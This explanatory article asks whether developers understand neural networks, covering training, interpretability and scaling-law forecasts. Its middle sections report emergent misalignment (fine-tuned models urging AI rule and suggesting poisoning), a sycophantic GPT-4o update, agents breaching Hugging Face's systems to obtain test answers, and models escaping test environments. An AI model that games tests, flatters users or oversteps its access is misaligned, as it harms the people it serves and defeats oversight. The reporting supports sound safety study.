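# Whether developers understand their AI systems, and whether self-driving cars are AI or only automation

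## How a program is written and how a neural network is trained

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing in which researchers try to make machines do things that people need intelligence to do, such as recognising a face, holding a conversation or driving through traffic. For decades most programmers in the field wrote the machines' instructions themselves. Neural networks now dominate the field. They are programs whose behaviour comes from a large collection of numbers that a computer adjusts automatically using data.

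Many AI developers say that they do not fully understand the systems they build, because nobody wrote those systems line by line. Others reply that engineers understand them well enough. People also disagree about whether a self-driving car is AI or ordinary automation, by which they mean a machine that follows rules people wrote. The two disputes are connected, because a car that ran only on hand-written rules would be a poor example of a machine its builders do not understand. The journalist Will Knight (2017) opened his much-cited article "The Dark Secret at the Heart of AI" with an experimental car from the chip maker Nvidia as an example of such a machine. He wrote that even the car's engineers might struggle to isolate the reason for any single action. More recently, VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, a column for the news site Axios, quote Alex Mallen of the AI safety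 organisation Redwood Research, who compares making an AI system to growing something.

Both disputes depend on the difference between writing a program and training a neural network. The difference is easiest to see in a task small enough to do both ways.

### A braking rule written by hand

Suppose a car is catching up with the vehicle ahead, and its software must decide whether to brake. Divide the gap by the closing speed (the speed at which the gap is shrinking) and the result is the time-to-collision, the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed. A programmer can then write:

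```
if distance / closing_speed < 2:
    brake
```

With 10 metres left and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, the time-to-collision is half a second, so the car brakes. With 30 metres left and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, the time is six seconds, so the car does not brake. A real program would first check that the gap is shrinking. This is a hand-written rule, in which a programmer has specified what the program does in each case.

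Real emergency-braking systems contain something close to it. *Development and Simulation-based Testing of a 5G-Connected Intersection AEB System* (2021) gives two seconds as the usual threshold in systems that warn the driver first and brake if the driver does not respond. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025) uses 1.4 seconds in its baseline system, based on how hard a car decelerates in an emergency stop. A car 15 metres behind another and closing at 10 metres per second would hit it in 1.5 seconds, so the two-second rule brakes and the 1.4-second rule does not. Each decision can be traced to one number, which an engineer chose for a reason.

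The rule's faults are just as easy to find. *Optimizing Collision Warnings* (2026) criticizes time-to-collision for assuming constant speed and ignoring brake lag and the particular car's maximum deceleration. An engineer who accepts this criticism knows which line of code to change. One published fix raises the threshold as the road gets more slippery.

A hand-written rule can grow long as repairs accumulate. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* describes a back-up braking monitor that Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026) built for a research vehicle in Munich. They chose measures, such as time-to-collision, that a rule can evaluate deterministically on cheap hardware, so the same readings always produce the same answer. The rule gives one score for how far an object blocks the car's path and another for how urgent braking has become. Either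 score can trigger the brake if it is conclusive, and the rule combines them if neither is. The monitor works beside a main driving system, and Pan and colleagues note that such systems increasingly rely on neural networks, which are not easy to inspect.

The braking rule was easy to write because distance and closing speed were already available and somebody knew how to combine them. Developers use neural networks because, for many other tasks, nobody knows how to write the rules. *Speech and Language Processing*, a university textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), gives the example of sorting reviews into favourable and unfavourable. A programmer might begin with a rule that a review containing "love" is favourable unless "don't" comes just before it, but language has too many such interactions for a person to list, and they change over time. A rule for picking out a pedestrian from the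 brightness values of a million pixels would be even harder to write.

### The same decision learned from examples

An artificial neuron is a small piece of arithmetic. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results, and adds one more number called the bias. For the braking task:

*z* = (distance weight × distance) + (speed weight × closing speed) + bias

A fixed formula, the sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^−*z*), then converts *z* to a number between 0 and 1, which the developer can treat as the probability that the car should brake. The car brakes if that number is above 0.5. The developer supplies a set of situations, each labeled 1 if braking was correct and 0 if it was not, instead of writing a rule about time-to-collision with a two-second threshold.

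Training starts with all three numbers at zero. To keep the figures small, this example measures distance in tens of metres and speed in tens of metres per second, so the case of 10 metres and 20 metres per second becomes 1 and 2. The neuron computes *z* = 0, which the sigmoid turns into 0.5, or even odds. The label is 1, so the error, output minus label, is −0.5.

The developer also needs a measure of how bad a wrong answer is, called the loss. The usual choice for a yes-or-no decision is the negative logarithm of the probability that the neuron gave to the correct answer, here −ln 0.5, or 0.69. Gradient descent is the procedure that reduces it. For each weight it works out the slope of the loss, that is, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. For this neuron, as Jurafsky and Martin show, the slope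 is simply the error multiplied by the input that belongs to the weight. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.1, the update runs:

- distance weight: 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) × 1 = 0.05
- speed weight: 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) × 2 = 0.10
- bias: 0 − 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.05

After this one complete training step, the neuron gives *z* = 0.30 and a probability of 0.57 on the same case, and the loss has fallen to 0.55.

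The distance weight is now positive, so a longer gap wrongly counts in favour of braking. This mistake shows up only with another example, in which the distance is 30 metres and the speed is 5 metres per second. The neuron gives a 0.56 probability of braking, but the label is 0. Because the distance is large, the correction mostly changes the distance weight.

| Stage of training | Distance weight | Speed weight | Bias |
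|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 10 m at 20 m/s, label "brake" | 0.050 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| After 30 m at 5 m/s, label "do not brake" | −0.119 | 0.072 | −0.006 |

Both signs are now sensible, and the neuron classifies both cases correctly, though the closer one only barely (0.505). By the two-second standard, it still misclassifies the car at 15 metres and 10 metres per second.

The hand-written rule's condition, "distance divided by speed is less than 2", is the same as "2 × speed − distance is greater than 0", so a neuron with a distance weight of −1, a speed weight of 2 and a bias of 0 reproduces the rule exactly. When the bias is near zero, the neuron's threshold in seconds is the speed weight divided by the size of the distance weight. After two examples, this threshold is about 0.6. Given enough examples labelled by the two-second rule, gradient descent will bring it close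 to 2. If the labels came instead from recordings of careful drivers, the threshold would end up near the margin those drivers keep, even if none of them had ever put it into words.

In this exercise, the developer chose the examples and their labels, the two measurements used as inputs, the form of the model (a weighted sum and a sigmoid), the loss, and the procedure with its learning rate. All of that is ordinary code, written by hand. The procedure set three numbers, called parameters. These alone distinguish a neuron that brakes for obstacles from one that, trained on other data, sorts restaurant reviews.

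### From three parameters to billions

A single neuron can separate "brake" from "do not brake" only with one straight line. To do more, developers connect many neurons in layers, so that the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, describes the standard arrangement as an input layer, an output layer and "hidden" layers in between, and calls a network "deep" if it has more than one hidden layer. The training step is the one above on a larger scale. Back-propagation works backwards through the layers from the error at the output to find the slope for every weight, and gradient descent then adjusts all the weights.

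The hidden layers remove the need for a person to decide what to measure. Somebody had to supply the braking neuron with distance and speed, but a network that receives a raw image can form its own intermediate measurements during training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than a hundred experts, gives the standard example, in which early layers may come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into faces or objects, although no programmer wrote code to detect any of them.

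The loss of a single neuron of this kind has at most one minimum, so gradient descent cannot settle in one that isn't the lowest. The loss of a network with several layers can have more than one minimum, and developers start the network's weights at small random values, so two training runs on the same data can end with different parameters.

The number of parameters grows quickly. *Advanced Longitudinal Control*, which uses a one-line braking rule as its baseline, also describes a small network that takes in a pair of coordinates and outputs a calibrated pair. The network has layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 neurons between its inputs and outputs, and roughly 660,000 parameters, counting every connection and bias.

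Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are many orders of magnitude larger. A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call a language model large when it is a neural network with many layers and parameters, trained on very large amounts of text. One of their examples, Llama 3.1 405B, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion words and pieces of words; the largest models have many trillions of parameters. Most of the training works like the braking exercise, with words in place of distances. The model predicts the next word, and the training program compares the prediction with the word that actually follows, which serves as the label, and adjusts the weights. To write an answer, the system picks a word using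 the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Such labels are not always available. In reinforcement learning, the developer instead writes a formula that scores results, called the reward, and training adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In Müller's example, a program learning the board game Go is given the goal of winning but no verdict on individual moves. For a car, the formula might subtract many points for a collision and a few for stopping unnecessarily. *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) trained a braking system in this way and tested it on a pedestrian in the road, with 10,000 trials at each time-to-collision. The system avoided every collision when the time-to-collision was above 1.5 seconds. In one recorded run, it braked gently at first and harder as the pedestrian came near, a pattern it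 learned in training. Language-model developers now use reinforcement learning late in training, for instance by rewarding correct answers to mathematical problems.

Training sets the parameters before anyone uses the system. Running the system, which engineers call "inference", applies those parameters to new inputs. Once the developer has fixed the braking neuron's three numbers, the neuron always gives the same output for the same input, just as the hand-written rule does. A language model's parameters also stay fixed while people talk to it. A user's message changes only the text the network works on and the intermediate results it computes, and the system retains nothing from the conversation after it ends. The model's answers to the same question can still vary, because the program may choose the next word partly at random.

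The braking neuron is easy to read because each weight applies to a named quantity. A distance weight of −1 means that greater distance counts against braking, and the ratio of the two weights is a time in seconds. A weight deep inside a large network multiplies the output of another neuron, which is itself a mixture of hundreds or thousands of others, and nobody named any of them. The weight's effect on the final answer also depends on what the rest of the network is doing. Tommi Jaakkola, a machine-learning researcher at MIT, told Knight that a person might be able to understand a very small network, but not one with thousands of units in each of perhaps hundreds of layers. The developer of Llama 3.1 405B can print every parameter and repeat any multiplication by hand, but reading the parameters at one per second would take almost 13,000 years, and none would have a label like "distance"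 or "closing speed".

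## The case that developers do not understand their AI systems

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, wrote that people outside the field are often alarmed to learn that developers do not understand how their own AI systems work, and that their alarm is justified. He contrasted these systems with ordinary software, in which a video game character speaks a line or a food-delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer put that behaviour there. When a language model summarises a financial document, he wrote, nobody knows "at a specific or precise level" why it chose certain words over others, or why it made a mistake in a task it usually gets right.

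Amodei takes his main comparison from Chris Olah, another founder of Anthropic and an early leader of interpretability, the study of what the internal parts of a trained network do. Olah says developers grow these systems more than they build them. A gardener chooses the species, waters the plant and puts up a trellis, which roughly determines where the plant grows but not its exact shape. A developer chooses the network's general design, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, and the network's internal mechanisms develop from there. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research made the same comparison to VandeHei and Allen, and added that AI developers have much less power to design particular behaviours than writers of traditional software do.

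### The steps of the argument

Set out in order, the reasoning is this:

1. Nobody writes the behaviour of a trained network. Developers write the training procedure and choose the data.
2. Training selects parameters by results alone. Gradient descent lowers the loss whether or not a person could follow the resulting computation.
3. The parameters come with no explanation of what they do.
4. Developers therefore learn what a system does mainly by testing it.

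The braking neuron satisfies the first two premises, but anyone can read it. The argument therefore depends mostly on the third premise, which holds only for networks too large and entangled to read. Even if such a network does not come with an explanation, researchers might still find one. Amodei would bet strongly that within five to ten years interpretability will be a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, and he set Anthropic the goal of detecting most model problems by 2027. He is concerned that developers do not understand their models now, and that AI may become very powerful before they do.

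The first premise also needs qualifying, because developers do aim at particular behaviours. They write model answers for the network to imitate and reward the responses they want. But they cannot state what the system will do in each case, as the programmer who wrote the two-second braking rule can. They can learn some of this by testing, but a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include.

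### What exactly is unknown

People who say that developers do not understand AI mean different things. Amodei means that developers do not know the mechanism that leads from an input to an output. He adds that without this knowledge they "cannot meaningfully predict" harmful behaviour and so struggle to rule it out. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, similarly said at a summit in Geneva in 2024 that his company had not solved interpretability, as VandeHei and Allen reported in an earlier column. His statement of September 2026, in a preview of the GPT-6 Astra model, is about AI's effects on the world. He wrote that AI was getting extremely capable and that "no one fully understands the consequences of this". An engineer could know what every parameter in Astra does and still not know how the model will affect the job market.

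Others worry that developers will lose a source of information they now have, the intermediate reasoning (called a chain of thought) that many recent models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs of trouble. In July 2025, Fortune reported that 40 researchers, some of them at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, had warned that they could soon lose the ability to understand such models (Nolan, 2025). By September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was telling reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder, according to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026). OpenAI said that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did and that nobody had intended this. That same week Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that stress-tests the alignment of its models (how well they keep to the goals their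 developers intended), wrote that checking for problems was starting to get really hard without new techniques such as interpretability.

TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI* summarises a June 2026 article in *Science* by Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL. They argue that a partial understanding of AI systems is useful if it lets people catch risks early, and they do not ask for an account of every parameter. They fear that people will lose even this partial understanding, and they describe two ways it could happen. In "operational opacity", AI systems design and refine other AI systems, so people can see the results improve but find it harder and harder to explain how. In "interactional opacity", systems that work together drift into forms of communication that make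 sense between machines but not to a person reading along. To address operational opacity, they propose that systems that help develop other systems should also produce explanations and supporting information that people can examine.

In an interview for Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*, Horvitz recalled his graduate work on Bayesian networks, which represent relationships between quantities as probabilities. The meaning of each part of such a network was clear, and "we kind of understood everything about what we were doing". The power of deep neural networks surprised him and many of his colleagues. In *A Moment in Time for AI*, Horvitz (2024) wrote that the capabilities of these models were emerging faster than understanding of their underlying principles. A general theory of why large networks learn so well would not necessarily explain why a particular model gave a particular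 answer.

Most of these people work for companies that sell AI, including Microsoft. Amodei writes that Anthropic will try to apply interpretability commercially "to create a unique advantage", and his essay also asks for export controls on chips to China, which would hold back some of his competitors. Altman's remarks also advertise how capable his product is. But admitting that they don't understand their systems also draws attention to a commercial weakness. Amodei notes that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, and that it can be a legal barrier in mortgage assessment, where the law requires an explanation for a decision. West and Mallen have no model to sell, though an AI safety organisation like Mallen's has its own reasons to draw attention to the danger. These interests don't settle whether the speakers are right. Cases in which a system did something its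 own developers had not expected are more useful evidence.

### Insecure code and malicious answers

The best-studied case began by accident, when Owain Evans, who founded the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleague Jan Betley were investigating how much language models can report about themselves. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) describes how they used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set of examples. After training on examples of risky choices, such as taking a gamble in place of a guaranteed $50, a model described its own approach to decisions as "bold", although the examples did not contain the word "risk".

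The researchers then fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for simple code and the reply contained a security flaw without warning the user. When asked to rate the security of its code from 1 to 100, the resulting model gave it 15, which was fair, and it rated its own alignment at 40. Betley's wife, the computer scientist Anna Sztyber-Betley, suggested asking the model for a napalm recipe, but it refused. The researchers then tried harmless questions and were shocked by the answers. Asked for philosophical thoughts, the model answered that AIs should rule the world and enslave humans. When a user said she had had enough of her husband, it suggested baking him muffins with antifreeze. The 6,000 examples contained nothing of the kind. The researchers named the effect "emergent misalignment".

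*Nature* published the study in January 2026. According to the journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time and gave misaligned answers to a set of eight unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. However, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the researchers picked those questions afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%, which is the fairer estimate of how often the model went wrong and still far higher than anyone would expect from training on insecure code.

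Several control experiments narrowed down the cause. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans (2025) explained that a model fine-tuned on secure code showed no misalignment. In practice, neither did a model fine-tuned on examples in which the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason, such as teaching a class. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* adds that the replies in this version were identical to those in the original insecure-code data. The flawed code alone therefore cannot account for the effect. It seems to matter that the replies harm a user who does not know about the flaw. The original insecure-code model also behaved quite differently from a "jailbroken" model, which was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model mostly refused such requests and gave malicious answers to innocent ones. The amount of data also mattered,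 since training on 500 different examples produced little misalignment.

Results tend to look obvious in hindsight, so the researchers surveyed AI safety specialists before publishing. They asked these specialists, whose job is to anticipate bad behaviour in language models, how surprising they would find various possible results. According to The Decoder, the specialists rated the actual results as highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

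Others have since reproduced the effect and found its limits. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in any of eight fields, from health to car maintenance, produced broad misalignment. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars listed robbing a bank first. Rewarding a model for bad advice during reinforcement learning had the same effect. Schreiber and Goldstein also reproduced the result in GPT-4o. They tested 12 models whose parameters anyone can download, with two training runs for each. Only two models, each with more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect in both runs. In five of the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping the training early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the coding skill.

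Some of the evidence is weaker still. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a study of downloadable models in which well under 1% of answers were misaligned, and in which the version given an educational reason for the insecure code also produced some misaligned answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes models that a few good examples seemed to cure almost at once, but traces much of this apparent cure to a difference in answer length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

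In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours* (2026), outside expert Carlos Carrasco-Farré of Toulouse Business School stresses that the experiments involve models modified in a particular way, not ordinary chatbots, and rates the risk to the general public as low. This limits what the experiments show about danger, but does little to weaken them as evidence that models can behave unexpectedly. An effect that depends on a model's size, the number of training steps and perhaps the length of the answers is harder to foresee than one that always appears.

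### An update that flattered its users

In another case, OpenAI was surprised by an update to a product that 500 million people were using every week, according to its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, which took about a day.

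OpenAI's post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes what changed in the update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with fresher data and changes to the use of memory. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding their approval probably made the model more sycophantic.

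The update had generally done well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, and the small share of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that a model had to pass before release measured sycophancy, although people at the company had been discussing the risk for some time. Some expert testers, who spend hours talking to each new model, reported that the updated model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their impression against the good test results, released the update, and later called this the wrong decision.

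The episode closely fits the fourth step of the argument. OpenAI had written the reward and chosen the data, but it still had to learn from tests, and then from the public, what kind of model they produced. Within a week, however, the company could give a plausible explanation by looking at what it had rewarded, without examining any parameters. Part of the failure was also an ordinary management mistake, since OpenAI had the testers' warning before the launch.

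### Agents outside their tests

The incidents of 2026 involved agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own using tools such as a command line. In July, OpenAI agents that were supposed to solve a coding test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get the answers. VandeHei and Allen quote the written reasoning of one agent, which wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", that the task was impossible, that other agents were doing the same, and that it should continue. The agents left so many records that the outside investigators had to give much of the analysis to other AI agents, which the investigators described as often unreliable. OpenAI slowed its most advanced training while it strengthened its security.

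Thorsten Holz, writing in *Science*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed within a few weeks that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, he credits the companies for reporting this but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it. In its own assessment of four such incidents, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported that its staff had told the models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

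These cases mix two kinds of surprise. The first is a wrongly configured network, a familiar human error that can let even a simple program do damage. The second is that the models carried on after writing down a reason to stop, or after seeing signs that the targets were real, which the developers had not foreseen. In the Hugging Face case, the agents' written reasoning gives at least a rough account of what happened, but that account came too late to prevent anything.

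### From surprise to ignorance

All these cases show that developers failed to predict something, but not that they knew nothing about how the system works. A person can know a system's mechanism without being able to predict its behavior, and the reverse is also possible. Amodei himself mentions cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change by a fixed, often short rule. The person who wrote the rule knows the entire mechanism but may still have to run the program to see what pattern appears. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes the reverse case, in which astronomers predicted the motions of the planets for a thousand years using epicycles, circles upon circles that do not correspond to anything in the sky.

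Recent work on fine-tuning has the same character as the epicycles. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, built a test of more than 5,000 questions, each of which asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will noticeably increase a given kind of bad behaviour. They scored forecasters by how well they ranked the cases that went wrong above those that did not, on a scale where guessing earns 0.5 and perfect ranking earns 1. Leading language models, shown 100 of the training examples, scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Chen and colleagues then built a forecaster that reached 0.80 on models stronger than any it had learned from. It combines four numbers:

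- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards the behaviour in question, as judged by an AI system that reads it
- how strongly the dataset pushes towards bad behaviour of any kind
- how often that behaviour appeared after earlier fine-tuning runs
- how often the model chose the bad answer before fine-tuning

A forecaster can get much better at predicting misalignment without looking inside the network or explaining how misalignment arises. The gain has limits. Chen and colleagues measured behaviour with multiple-choice questions, and they say that forecasts are not yet reliable enough to guide the choice of training data in practice.

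Surprise is only indirect evidence of ignorance about mechanisms. More direct evidence is that researchers who have studied emergent misalignment closely still disagree about what causes it. Evans suggested early on that a malicious assistant is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious in general, and no example pushes the other way. Wang and colleagues found support for a similar explanation. They compared the activity inside GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and isolated a pattern they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. They also found that about 200 good examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused.

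Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, reject the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They found that the internal direction associated with misalignment in a model trained on bad medical advice had almost nothing in common with the one in a model trained on insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Rewriting the training examples from advice into code, or the reverse, cut the effect by about half on average, even though the content stayed the same.

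Their own account starts from the original model, before fine-tuning. They measured how close its internal representation of a question was to the average of its representations of the training data. The closer the question, the more malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset (−1 would be a perfect relationship between greater distance and less malice). This is good evidence that the effect is not random, and it shows that inspecting a network's internal activity can help predict where misalignment will appear. It does less to explain why training on such data produces malice.

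By the summer of 2026, researchers could reproduce the effect, reverse it and partly predict it, and some had found internal patterns that control it in particular models, but they had no agreed explanation for it. This falls short of what people would normally call understanding a machine, though it is too blunt to say that developers do not understand their systems.

### Whether the ignorance is unprecedented

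Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". VandeHei and Allen go further, writing that leading companies had never before created whole divisions to understand what they had made. Both claims are hard to defend if taken literally. Amodei concedes in a footnote that people understand many natural and artificial systems in principle but not in detail, such as economies and cellular automata.

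Some historical parallels are closer. Farmers bred wheat and cattle for thousands of years by judging only by results, without knowing anything about genes. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but pharmacologists didn't find out how it relieves pain until the 1970s. Drug companies have long paid scientists to discover how their own products work. Engineers were improving steam engines before physicists had worked out the theory of heat.

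The farmer did not make the cow's genome and could not read it, and the chemists at Bayer did not make the human body. The developer of a language model, by contrast, has a complete copy of it, can change any number in it and can repeat any calculation exactly, but does not know what all those numbers do together. People who design cellular automata also have complete access to them, but they at least know the rule, because they wrote it.

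Amodei's examples of the game character and the delivery app support the narrower claim that, in most programs people used before neural networks spread, someone who wanted to know why something happened could usually look for the instruction responsible. In Horvitz's Bayesian networks, every part had a stated meaning. A developer who wants to know why GPT-4o told someone to bake antifreeze into a muffin has no such instruction to look for.

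## The case that developers understand their systems well enough

Developers may know a good deal about a system even when they cannot point to the instruction behind one of its answers. They have a complete record of its arithmetic, they can often forecast how well a larger version will perform, and they can test it for as long as they have time and money. People who think this is enough argue that engineers and doctors have long relied on things they understood no better. They rarely claim that anyone can read a large network the way an engineer reads the two-second braking rule.

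### Nothing is hidden from the developer

In November 2026 the physicist Barak Shoshany asked an audience at a university's "AI Day" who fully understands how models such as GPT and Claude work, with employees of the big AI companies among the options. The answer on his slide was that AIs are black boxes and no one fully understands them. James Henry, an amateur researcher in the audience, was there to give a talk arguing that AI is not a black box. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain* (Henry, 2026), a blog post about the day, he agrees that no one fully understands these models but distinguishes this from the claim that no one can look inside them. People who use a model over the internet see only the text they send and receive, but anyone who holds the parameters can read the model's internal state layer by layer.

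The developer of a language model can record the output of every neuron while the model writes an answer, then run the same input again with one neuron switched off and see what changes. Scientists in other fields have no tools as good for studying their subjects. At the same event, Henry met a neuroscientist whose laboratory studies reading through 64 channels of electrical signals from the brain, and who cannot switch off parts of a living brain nearly so cleanly.

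But a developer can know every step without knowing why the steps produce a particular behaviour. Llama 3.1 405B performs roughly 800 billion multiplications and additions, about two for each parameter, to produce one piece of a word. Suppose OpenAI printed a record of every such calculation the fine-tuned GPT-4o made when it suggested antifreeze muffins. An engineer could check any line and find the arithmetic correct. The engineer could also see which numbers gave "antifreeze" a high probability, but the record would not show why training on insecure code had led to those numbers, or whether a user who phrased the complaint differently would get the same advice. The engineer can answer such questions about the braking neuron, because "2 × speed − distance is greater than 0" covers every case, including those that nobody has run.

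Switching neurons off helps developers understand a system by showing which parts matter. Each experiment covers only one input, though, and the same neuron may do something different on another.

Henry compares language models with *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does. He concludes that incomplete understanding is ordinary in science and does not make the worm a black box. The example also supports the opposing case, because it shows how little a full diagram can explain, even for a very small nervous system. However, the worm's diagram leaves out how strongly each connection acts, whereas developers have every weight in a language model, though there are billions of them.

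This disagreement is partly about what "black box" means. Developers have complete access to their language models, so the models are not black boxes to them if the term means a system whose workings are hidden, but they could still be if it means a system whose workings nobody understands.

### Developers can forecast the results of training

Training a large model costs too much for a company to do it several times and keep the best result, so developers have learned to forecast the outcome from smaller models. They mainly forecast the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that performance improves in a regular way as developers add parameters, data or computing power, with trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. A formula that describes such a trend is called a scaling law. Dario Amodei, the chief executive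 who says that developers do not understand their models, co-wrote the paper and so helped establish the best method of forecasting them.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models at DeepMind, the largest with about 16 billion parameters, and fitted this formula to the results:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28

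*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be certain which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the added loss from having a limited number of parameters, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. Each doubling of the parameters cuts the second term by 21%, and each doubling of the data cuts the third by 18%.

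For a small model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 20 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.69 + 0.354 + 0.536, or 2.58. This means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 1 in 13. The formula can be extrapolated to 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the size of the Chinchilla model that the team went on to train, which takes about 4,900 times as much computation. The loss is then 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or 1.94, which corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 7.

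The constants are less certain than they look. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) re-estimated them from 240 of the original results and got 482 instead of 406.4 for one of them, with a standard error of about 125. A statistical test firmly rejected the published set of constants as a whole. The practical advice has held up better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tried three ways of counting the models' parameters, and each time the best use of a fixed amount of compute was to train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

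OpenAI made a real forecast of this kind for GPT-4, using a simpler formula, *L* = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *C* is the amount of computation used in training. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI fitted the constants to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation. Shortly after the main run began, and without using any partial results, it accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data.

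The company also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve the short programming problems in the HumanEval test. It left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated from models that had used up to 1,000 times less computation. The forecasts were good for five groups, but GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest. In another test, Hindsight Neglect, models judge whether a bet was worth taking, whatever its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on it than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so simply extending the earlier results would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

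A company can therefore know its model's loss in advance without being sure what the model will be able to do. According to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models trained to the same loss on the same mixture of data have similar abilities, even when their designs differ, but the relationship between loss and a given ability is not always predictable. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, jumped, were too noisy, or showed no trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell in one study but followed a clean trend in another that used some of the same training data. Lourie and colleagues say better methods may solve the problem, since training neural networks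 was also once notoriously difficult and is now routine.

Methods for forecasting training results are improving. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard scaling curve. However, its forecaster is a neural network, so its accuracy may not show that people understand neural networks. The same caveat applies to *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested how well language models could predict the rest of a training run from its settings and first fifth. A score of 0 meant the forecast was no better than assuming that nothing would change, and 1 meant it was perfect. On smooth loss curves, the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, they scored 0.43 and 0.13.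 No method reliably identified in advance which runs would fail.

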